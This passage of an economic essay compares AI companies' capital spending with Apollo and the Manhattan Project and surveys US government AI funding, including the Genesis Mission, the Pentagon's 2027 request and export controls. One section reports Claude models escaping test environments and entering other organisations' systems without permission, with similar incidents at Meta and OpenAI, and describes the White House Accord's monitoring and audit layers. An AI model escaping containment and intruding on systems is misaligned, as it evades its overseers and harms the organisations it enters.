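ChatGPT persuaded far more people than the formula had. Its model was only modestly better than those OpenAI already sold to developers, but anyone could type in a question and judge the answer. Total spending still did not jump at once. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Meta and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cut their capital spending in 2023. Google declared an internal "Code Red" but took more than a year to speed up its construction noticeably. Microsoft moved first, raising its capital spending by 45% in 2023 and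 83% in 2024.

Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and had the best view of both the technology and the demand for it, so its early start supports the idea that ChatGPT caused the surge. The other companies' delay probably reflects the time it takes to order chips and find sites with enough electricity. A British calculation was enough to persuade Bush and Roosevelt to back the bomb in 1941, but most of the large companies did not sharply raise their spending until about four years after OpenAI's formula became public.

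These companies may not have concluded from ChatGPT that AGI was near. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts how often they mention superintelligence when they report their results, and finds no mentions by Amazon or Google in October 2026. Executives may believe more than they tell shareholders, but in public they talk about demand for cloud computing. This looks much more like Loosemore and Goertzel's second prediction, an investment boom like the internet's, than like their race between governments. As Tomasik expected, companies have invested massively well before AI reached human level.

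### Six times Apollo's peak share

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for several years, such as buildings and computer chips. The table uses the totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest networks of data centres, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. The shares are based on an assumed US GDP of about $26 trillion in 2022, $32 trillion in 2026 and $34 trillion in 2027.

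| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of US GDP | Multiple of Apollo's peak (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | 0.61% | 1.5 |
| 2023 | $154 billion | 0.55% | 1.4 |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 0.82% | 2.1 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.4% | 3.4 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion | 2.4% | 6.1 |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | 3.2% | 8.1 |

Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* gives a lower 2025 total of about $380 billion, probably because it leaves out some of the equipment that companies get on long leases. The research group Epoch AI includes such leases for five companies and finds that their spending grew 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, doubling about every 15 months.

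Analysts expect spending to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Their forecasts depend partly on the companies' stated plans, which have been rising. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of just over $640 billion that year. By October, according to Fitzgerald, they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, and all four expected to spend more in 2027.

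In 2022, before ChatGPT, the companies were already spending a larger share of GDP than Apollo did at its peak, on ordinary data centres and Amazon's warehouses. The increase since then, $618 billion a year or 1.9% of GDP, is therefore a fairer measure of the boom. It is nearly five times Apollo's peak share. Some of that growth would have happened without AI, but spending had stopped rising in 2023.

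The boom's share of GDP is also a poor measure of willingness to sacrifice, because shareholders hope to get their money back with a profit, while taxpayers gave up Apollo's money for good. It does show how much of the economy's output goes into the boom, though capital expenditure leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity bills, and Apollo's budget included costs of that kind.

### How much is for AI, and how much is American

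No company publishes the exact share of its capital spending that goes on AI. Amazon's total needs the largest correction, because the company also builds warehouses and launches satellites. Platformonomics says the most common error in this field is counting all of Amazon's spending as data centres, which inflated the 2025 total by almost $40 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital spending, or 65%. If that proportion held for the whole year, about $75 billion of Amazon's planned $220 billion would go on things other than data centres.

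Google's spending is harder to divide because Search, YouTube, cloud customers and AI models share the same computing infrastructure. Nearly all of the money goes on that infrastructure, with about 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centres.

This uncertainty is too small to change the comparison with Apollo. Matching Apollo's peak share would take about $128 billion in 2026, and AI spending would fall below that only if it made up less than a sixth of the $777 billion.

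The totals also include American companies' spending on data centres abroad and leave out smaller builders in the United States. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) instead counts projects in the United States, whoever owns them. It estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. A one-gigawatt campus, five times the size, costs about $41 billion. At that price, Apollo's peak share would pay for about three gigawatts a year.

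Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. Together with early work on later projects, that would cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. A slide deck from Columbia Business School, where he teaches, gives averages for earlier American investment booms:

- railroads, 1865 to 1890: 2.4% of GDP
- highways, 1956 to 1973: 1.6%
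- electrification, 1905 to 1925: 1.1%
- telecommunications, 1996 to 2003: 0.8%

The earlier figures measure what people built, whereas the AI figure depends on projects that developers may delay or cancel. The same slides give only 2.8% for AI, so the estimate has already changed considerably. But even 2.8% is more than three times the figure for the telecommunications boom, the one closest to what Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind.

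In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data-centre construction alone had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, rather than 2% or 3%. The effect was this small because companies import most of the equipment, and imports add nothing to GDP. The rise in share prices that came with the construction roughly doubled the effect, because people who feel richer spend more.

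### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

Most AI companies buy their chips from Nvidia, so we can check the totals above against its accounts. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia's revenue from data-centre products was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. At that quarter's rate, Nvidia's customers spend that much on data-centre products in about 103 days.

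But Nvidia's figure covers three months of worldwide sales, while the $122 billion covers a year and is a share of the American economy alone. Four such quarters would total $430 billion, or 3.5 times the Manhattan Project's equivalent, so American buyers would need to account for only 28% of sales to match it. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives sales to hyperscalers, most of which are American, as $60.1 billion for the quarter. At that rate, they would spend $240 billion a year, about twice the Manhattan Project's equivalent.

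Profit makes a larger difference than geography. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after direct product costs, so a year's worth of these chips costs it only about $108 billion to make.

| Nvidia's data-centre business, at an annual rate | Amount | Compared with $122 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | $430 billion | 3.5 times |
| Sales to hyperscalers only | $240 billion | 2 times |
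| All sales, at Nvidia's direct cost | $108 billion | 0.9 times |

The Manhattan Project paid no such margins. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Measured by the labour and materials used, Nvidia's output is therefore about the size of the Manhattan Project at its peak, rather than several times larger. A government that could dictate prices, as Washington could in wartime, could buy the same number of chips for much less than companies now pay.

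Other costs bring the AI spending figure back up. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that every $100 of computing equipment needs another $46 of buildings and power supply. Nvidia's sales also leave out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Berg and Ho estimate that Google's chips made up around 25% of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

### Why it was not beyond private means

In 2020 Levin and Maas described a crash programme for AGI as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. Scaled to the economy at the time, the Manhattan Project and Apollo would each have had a budget of about $80 billion a year. They thought this was "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and that only a few of the wealthiest states could afford it.

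In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google each had capital spending above $80 billion. In 2026 those three and Meta will each exceed $122 billion, which is as large a share of today's economy as the Manhattan Project was of the economy in the 1940s. Amazon will exceed that amount even without counting its spending on warehouses and satellites.

Levin and Maas had judged what private companies could afford by their research budgets, which exceeded $10 billion a year at only five technology companies. Capital spending would have been a better measure, because progress had come to depend on equipment. The hyperscalers' combined capital spending was $97 billion in 2020, more than the supposed limit, though no single company came close to that limit.

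They were right about how companies would behave. They wrote that Silicon Valley would invest far more heavily if a laboratory could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach, and investors did so on a less convincing case than that.

The main reason is expected profit, which neither the bomb nor the Moon landing could offer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and believes AWS could have a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. If he's even half right, spending $220 billion in one year is a reasonable bet. Companies also fear their rivals. A company that stops building may lose its existing customers to one that continues, and Google risks losing its search business to chatbots, including its own.

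AI companies can also sell something at every stage. A half-finished uranium plant was worthless to anyone but the Army, and a Moon rocket that fell short would have earned nothing. A language model that falls far short of AGI can still write software and answer customers' questions. *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026. If a model disappoints, its developer can use the same chips to train another or rent them out.

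The companies were also very rich before they started. In 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft took in $580 billion in cash from their operations, $164 billion more than their capital spending that year. Lenders were eager to provide more when the companies wanted it. When Google offered a 100-year bond, investors asked for ten times the amount on sale.

The failed expectation matters because Levin and Maas, like Loosemore and Goertzel, assumed that only a state could pay for the final stage. But nobody planned this spending as a crash programme for AGI. The companies use much of their new capacity to serve customers, and they duplicate one another's work. A state that spent the same amount on AGI alone might reach it sooner, so the companies' spending doesn't prove that they can do everything Levin and Maas had in mind.

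### Five laboratories and their suppliers

A handful of companies develop nearly all of the leading American models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Several Chinese companies are not far behind. They specialise in freely downloadable models, but fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI use such models.

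Nobody publishes a full account of how much computing power each company holds, but capital spending gives a rough idea. The table combines 2025 figures from Platformonomics with 2026 plans from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. It uses the top of each range.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 plan | Share of the five companies' 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $135 billion | $220 billion | 27% |
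| Alphabet (Google) | $92 billion | $205 billion | 25% |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $170 billion | 21% |
| Meta | $72 billion | $145 billion | 18% |
| SpaceX | | $88 billion | 11% |

Amazon's share would fall to about 19% without its warehouses and satellites, and SpaceX's total includes rockets. No company has much more than a quarter. Berg and Ho got a similar result using a different method in 2025. They estimated that merging American AI computing would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had, which implies that it held 20% to 25% at the time.

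The table lists computing power by owner, which is a poor guide to who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they rent most of their computing power, largely from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google therefore rents computing power to a direct competitor, and Amazon is the largest spender although neither it nor Microsoft is on the Federal Reserve economists' list of leading laboratories. Each laboratory also divides its capacity between small experiments, training new models and running finished ones for customers, so it could devote a much smaller share to a single attempt at AGI than the table suggests.

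Ownership of chips may also be spreading. Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers, such as smaller cloud companies and manufacturers, nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion a quarter, growing faster than its sales to hyperscalers. Supply is much more concentrated than ownership, since so many competitors depend on one designer.

The boom is thus a collection of separate projects. It resembles the American bomb effort before the Army took over, except that nobody has the authority to choose between the laboratories. No company has built AGI.

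### If investors stop paying

Private funding can disappear faster than a government programme. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their cash from operations for the first time in 2026. In the year to September, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow (the money left after capital spending) of $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at all but Microsoft.

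The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Chicago Booth reports that they passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026.

Much of the newer borrowing does not appear in the companies' own accounts. For example, a separate company owns Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana, and Meta holds a 20% stake. Other investors supply most of the money, and Meta promises to rent the buildings. It also guarantees those investors a certain return if it doesn't renew the lease. Meta avoids most of the initial cost and keeps the debt off its balance sheet, but it still bears much of the risk. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes this structure as common.

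These arrangements make financial problems harder to detect and help them spread. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that lenders depend on a small number of tenants and on equipment that may go out of date before borrowers repay their loans. Google, for example, expects its servers to last six years. Long-term orders also tie the companies together, and someone would have to bear the losses if demand fell suddenly. Google has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, and Nvidia has $390 billion of commitments to its own suppliers.

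On October 30, 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel gave a poor forecast. Growth had also slowed in the advertising and online shopping businesses that help pay for AI at Google and Amazon.

Economists disagree on how much of this is alarming. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks to financial stability moderate in January, but argued that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. Furman worries more about share prices than about construction, because a fall in share prices could reverse much of the recent growth in spending.

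If the AI boom collapsed, the government could step in with funding. Officials who saw AI as a contest with China might not accept a long pause, and the United States rescued banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009, when those officials would say less was at stake. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the suggestion within a day, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had several leading AI companies and that others would replace any that failed. It is easy to rule out a bailout during a boom, so his statement is weak evidence of what the government would do after a crash.

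The size of the boom is a better reason to doubt a full government rescue. Replacing all of the hyperscalers' capital spending would cost 2.4% of GDP a year. The total is already close to the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. Government spending on Apollo's scale would cover about a sixth of what companies buy now. That might keep one or two laboratories going, but the field would shrink.

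The government might not need to step in. If lenders refused all new loans, the four largest companies could still pay for a great deal out of their own income. They took in $580 billion in 2025, which as a share of the economy is more than four times Apollo's peak, although a general slump would reduce that income. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older businesses to support them, so they would probably have to shrink, find new backers or sell themselves to one of the companies that rent them computers.

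The telecommunications crash after 2000 suggests what might happen to AI equipment if the boom ends in a crash. Several companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and new owners bought the cable cheaply and used it for years. The US government did not take over the industry. AI chips lose their value much faster than cable does, but data centres and power connections last longer. A government that wanted its own AGI project could then buy them for far less than they cost to build.

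## What the United States government has funded since 2022

The US government has responded to striking AI results since 2022 mainly with export controls, testing agreements and help for private builders. It has not started a crash programme for AGI. Its best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, has commitments of a little over $5 billion, about 4% of what the government would spend in 2026 if it matched Apollo's peak share of GDP. The Pentagon asked for far more money in April 2026, but over half of it was for drones, and the funding depended on a special budget bill.

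### DeepSeek, a Sputnik moment without the money

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that worked through problems step by step and matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Anyone could download it. DeepSeek said the computing for the underlying model's final training run cost only $5.6 million, not counting research, failed experiments or buying the chips. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

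The investor Marc Andreessen, who had advised Donald Trump's transition team, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the phrase spread quickly in Washington. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" but also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. After R1, officials believed that China was close behind, but not necessarily that AGI was within reach.

The largest announcement of that month came on January 21, when OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle were at the White House to present Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. It came six days before the fall in Nvidia's shares and was not a response to R1. The money was private, and Trump offered help with permits and electricity.

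The government's next steps cost it very little. Several agencies banned DeepSeek's app from their devices. In April the Commerce Department began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. In May the White House proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half while sparing AI research, but Congress later rejected most of the cut. The administration released its AI Action Plan in July. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes the plan as a strategy to speed up private innovation and build infrastructure, on the grounds that winning the AI race was a national security imperative.

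R1 was not a Sputnik moment by the definition used here, because no rapid rise in public funding followed it. After Sputnik, NASA's budget grew eightfold in three years. The Genesis Mission came ten months after R1. Fear of China probably helped to bring the mission about, but the gap is too long to credit R1 in particular.

### Hacking, mathematics and a voluntary test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company first gave it only to selected organisations, to let them repair their systems. The UK AI Security Institute found it was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

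On June 2, Trump signed an executive order directing the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Mythos or any other model, but its timing and subject suggest a connection to Mythos. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

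Developers can refuse, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. It also set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share the work of finding and fixing software flaws. The order provided no new money, and its only passage about grants directed the budget office to check whether existing programmes had money for people developing AI tools that find such flaws.

The government did not publish the full testing framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to release it, because Congress was trying to write rules for the same models.

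Mathematical results seem to have affected the budget even less. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon had published its 2027 budget request before either result, so neither can explain it. The $5 billion for Genesis also came before the Riemann proof. A proof may be better evidence of general reasoning than a break-in, but a break-in gives officials something to defend against, which perhaps matters more to a government deciding what to do within weeks.

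### The White House Accord

Over the summer of 2026, the hacking problem moved from tests to real systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents.

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

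1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

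The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new regulatory requirements but left open the possibility of later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation in response to a series of safety failures, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

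Neither account mentions any federal money, and the companies would presumably pay the auditors themselves. Reuters reported in December that the White House had given the companies until the end of 2026 to form the internal teams and hire the auditors. This demand made the promise more definite but did not come with a grant.

The name is misleading. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but an executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Funding that an agency now announces for "super intelligence" may therefore go to more limited AI, such as a program that designs enzymes.

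### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It told the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, which would include AI models trained on that data and AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

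The comparison with the bomb has some historical basis, since the department's laboratory system grew out of the Manhattan Project. But Genesis has a different goal, which is to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Reaching that goal would be even harder to recognise than reaching AGI, because researchers disagree about how to measure scientific productivity.

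Genesis had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government would put $5 billion into AI for science. The money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and would pay for research awards, datasets and facilities (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kratsios confirmed at the same hearing that total federal funding for research was set to fall in 2027.

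Some or all of the $5 billion is therefore money that agencies have redirected from within a shrinking total. The president's request for 2027 would cut all spending outside defence by $73 billion, or 10%, according to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026). Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads Genesis, has disputed reports that his office diverted research funds to Genesis. Even if he is right, Kratsios named other agencies as the source of the $5 billion. Congress paid for Apollo, by contrast, by raising NASA's total budget.

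The money also goes to a great many recipients. The Energy Department received more than 5,000 applications in its first competition, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, and chose 278 projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) breaks them down by who leads them:

- 168 by universities
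- 87 by the department's own national laboratories
- 19 by companies
- 4 by nonprofit organisations

The projects involve 342 institutions. The department had offered $293 million in that competition, or about $1 million a project if divided equally. The largest award was $60 million over three years, for using AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added 12 larger awards totaling $159 million, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. By comparison, DARPA signed 39 contracts in the first year of Strategic Computing.

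Nearly all the projects apply AI to a scientific problem. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists a simulated copy of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, faster calculations in particle physics, maps of underground heat, and better ways to extract rare-earth elements. A few could also improve AI itself. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, leads a project to design microchips quickly, but the chips are for space and other extreme environments, not data centres.

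Researchers on Genesis also get access to advanced models that companies make available. Genesis largely uses these existing models, whereas a programme to build AGI would try to produce such models itself.

Apollo's peak share of GDP would be about $128 billion a year today, and at that rate $5 billion would last two weeks. Agencies will probably take more than a year to spend the $5 billion, but if they spent it all in one year, it would be 0.016% of GDP, about seven times the share that Strategic Computing took in the 1980s.

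Research on AI itself gets less. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the foundation's AI investment at over $700 million a year, including the use of AI in other sciences. That is almost exactly the same share of GDP that Strategic Computing cost.

### The Pentagon's request for 2027

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requested far more for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Of the $1,450 billion it requested, $1,100 billion would go through the usual annual process. The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority.

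The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $102.5 billion in that second part for "next generation technology and autonomy". If the department spent it all in one year, that would be about 0.3% of GDP, or roughly three-quarters of Apollo's peak share. No other recent federal request has come as close to Apollo's scale, but only a small part of the money would pay for AI research.

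The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes **$53.6 billion for drones**. The department would spend $16.9 billion of this on buying uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles, $14.4 billion on defending against enemy drones, $13.5 billion on supplying its own drones in the field and $4.3 billion on training and personnel. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and control systems that let machines work together. The request includes another $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

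The plan includes $46 billion for computing. The department currently buys graphics processors in small, disconnected batches. It wants to replace these with large centres it owns, some capacity run by contractors, and smaller units that can travel with troops. It also wants a "strategic training core" so the military could train its own models. A Pentagon official called the initiative an "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop, a military technology news site.

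**AI projects** account for $2.9 billion. Of this, $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the details are secret. The remaining $500 million is for projects that use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance.

The drone money is a response to recent wars, not to AGI. The department cites lessons from those conflicts, and in Ukraine cheap drones have sunk warships and stopped armoured columns. DroneXL (2026) reports that the office in charge of autonomous warfare received $225.9 million in 2026 and would get $54.6 billion under the request, about 240 times as much. That office took over a Biden-era programme that had struggled to meet its targets for getting drones to troops. Governments can evidently request an enormous increase within a single budget cycle when a weapon has already worked in another country's war.

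The computing request is more relevant to AGI, because AI companies spend so much on training compute. It had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*, which looked at the part of the request that covers buying equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus suggests that $46 billion would pay for slightly more than one gigawatt, though military security would probably reduce that. The spending would make the Pentagon a major owner of computing power, but Amazon alone planned to spend nearly five times as much in 2026. The department describes the centres as support for its military missions and does not set AGI as a goal.

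The government's purchases from AI companies are small by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The maximum total of $800 million is less than half a day of the five largest builders' planned capital spending in 2026.

Congress had not approved the drone money when the fiscal year began. On October 14, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In June, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it would give up some traditional weapons to buy drones if the reconciliation bill failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Funding for the computing centres also depends on reconciliation.

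### Is AI still 1% of the defence budget?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks talk of an AI arms race is exaggerated. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he estimated that AI makes up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He thinks militaries are competing to put the technology to use, and expects organisation and culture to matter more than spending.

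How the new request compares with his figure depends on what counts as AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts the total for AI and the networks that connect commanders across the services at $58.5 billion, which includes the $46 billion for computing.

| What counts as AI | Amount | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks, without the computing request | $12.5 billion | 1.1% of $1,100 billion |
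| Computing and AI projects in the reconciliation request | $48.9 billion | 3.4% of $1,450 billion |
| AI and command networks, with the computing request | $58.5 billion | 4.0% of $1,450 billion |
| The same, plus all drones and autonomous systems | $132.7 billion | 9.2% of $1,450 billion |

The last row is too high for Scharre's purposes, because people fly most drones by remote control and much of that money is for warehouses, interceptors and training. Some programmes may also appear in it twice. The 4.0% is also an upper estimate, because command networks are only partly AI. The department might not spend the $46 billion in one year. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in fiscal 2027, so the rest may fall in later years or under other headings.

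Scharre's estimate therefore holds for money that goes through the regular process. If Congress passes the computing request in full, AI's share will be three or four times what he estimated. That would be a large change for the Pentagon, but AI would still get only 4% of the defence budget, whereas Kennedy instructed NASA that everything it did should serve one goal.

### Land, loans, chips and threats

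Most federal help for AI since 2022 has not been research grants, and much of it doesn't appear in any AI budget.

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. Congress passed it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, because of chip shortages during the pandemic and dependence on Taiwan. Spread over five years, the subsidies came to about 0.03% of GDP a year. In August 2025 the Trump administration bought about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants the company had not yet been paid and money from a military chip programme. Intel makes few of the chips that train leading models, so the purchase was more an investment in manufacturing than in AI.

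A tax law of July 2025 probably matters more to the companies building data centres, because it lets them deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers saves $21 billion in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $4.2 billion a year. The total is the same, so the law works like an interest-free loan of $16.8 billion, repaid over the next four years. Any business can use the deduction, but few others buy equipment on this scale.

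The government has also offered land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Companies would pay for the buildings and operate them, whereas the Army paid for and owned the plants at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. The department also lent $1 billion in November 2025 to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy for 20 years.

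The Pentagon wants to lend more. Its 2027 budget request includes $20 billion to support loans by its Office of Strategic Capital, which is authorized to lend up to $200 billion, and $1 billion for a fund that could take stakes in companies. AI hardware is one of many possible uses, which also include minerals, energy and shipping. Missiles and rare metals are much more prominent in the request as a whole.

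Export controls cost almost nothing and are the policy aimed most directly at keeping the US lead over China. The Biden administration barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and tightened the rules a year later. The Trump administration has been less consistent. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. This suggests that the administration does not believe it is in a sprint with China to build AGI.

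The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president pay companies to expand production and order them to put government contracts first. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office.

The law came up again in February 2026, when Hegseth warned that he might invoke it to force Anthropic to cooperate with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company went to court. Although the dispute was over the use of an existing model, it showed that officials were prepared to consider compelling a leading laboratory, which would cost much less than building a rival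 to it.

### Why there has been no Apollo for AGI

The simplest explanation is that the state doesn't need to pay because companies already do. American technology companies are spending about six times Apollo's peak share, and even another $50 billion from the Treasury would add little to the total. This explains why the government pays for things that the market undersupplies, such as particle physics, secret computing centres and drones, and offers permits, land and tax relief for everything else. The Action Plan and the accord both leave the most advanced models to private companies.

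Private spending can explain why the government doesn't pay for AGI development, but not why it accepts so little control over AGI. Officials who thought that the first AGI would decide the contest with China might want to control it however much companies were spending.

Doubts about AGI would explain both the decision to sell H200 chips to China and why the accord is voluntary. In August 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks argued that forecasts of a rapid takeoff to AGI had turned out wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

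But Sacks and Krishnan spoke before the 2026 results, and officials may have changed their minds since. Trump's language is much grander. He expects AI to surpass the Industrial Revolution and wants Congress to write "super intelligence" into law. His use of that phrase is weak evidence that he believes in AGI, because he applies it to all AI, including a website for federal services.

Slow budgets are the third possibility, and the Pentagon's request is the best evidence for it. Officials asked for nothing for sovereign AI computing in 2025 or 2026, then asked for $46 billion. Genesis waited eight months for a budget figure. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a stopgap law, for the first time in its history. The committee wants "steady, predictable,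 and consistent funding increases" and doubts that one-time sums are enough, which is a bad sign for a crash programme that depends on a one-time sum.

Apollo's budget also grew slowly and did not approach its peak until fiscal 1964, but the comparison still counts against this explanation. Less than two years after Gagarin's flight, Apollo was already taking 0.10% of GDP. A similar time after DeepSeek released R1, Genesis had commitments of at most 0.016% of GDP, much of it taken from other research. More importantly, slow procedures can't explain why no president has asked Congress to fund AGI, although a congressional commission recommended such a programme in 2024. Within six weeks of Gagarin's flight, Kennedy had asked Congress to fund a Moon landing.

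Private spending and official doubt together fit the record better. If private spending is the main reason, federal funding should rise when investors lose confidence. If doubt is the main reason, funding should rise when officials see something that convinces them, even during a boom. The fiscal 2028 request, normally due in February 2027, will be the first full budget the White House has prepared since the hacking incidents and the Riemann proof.

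## State funding in China and the European Union

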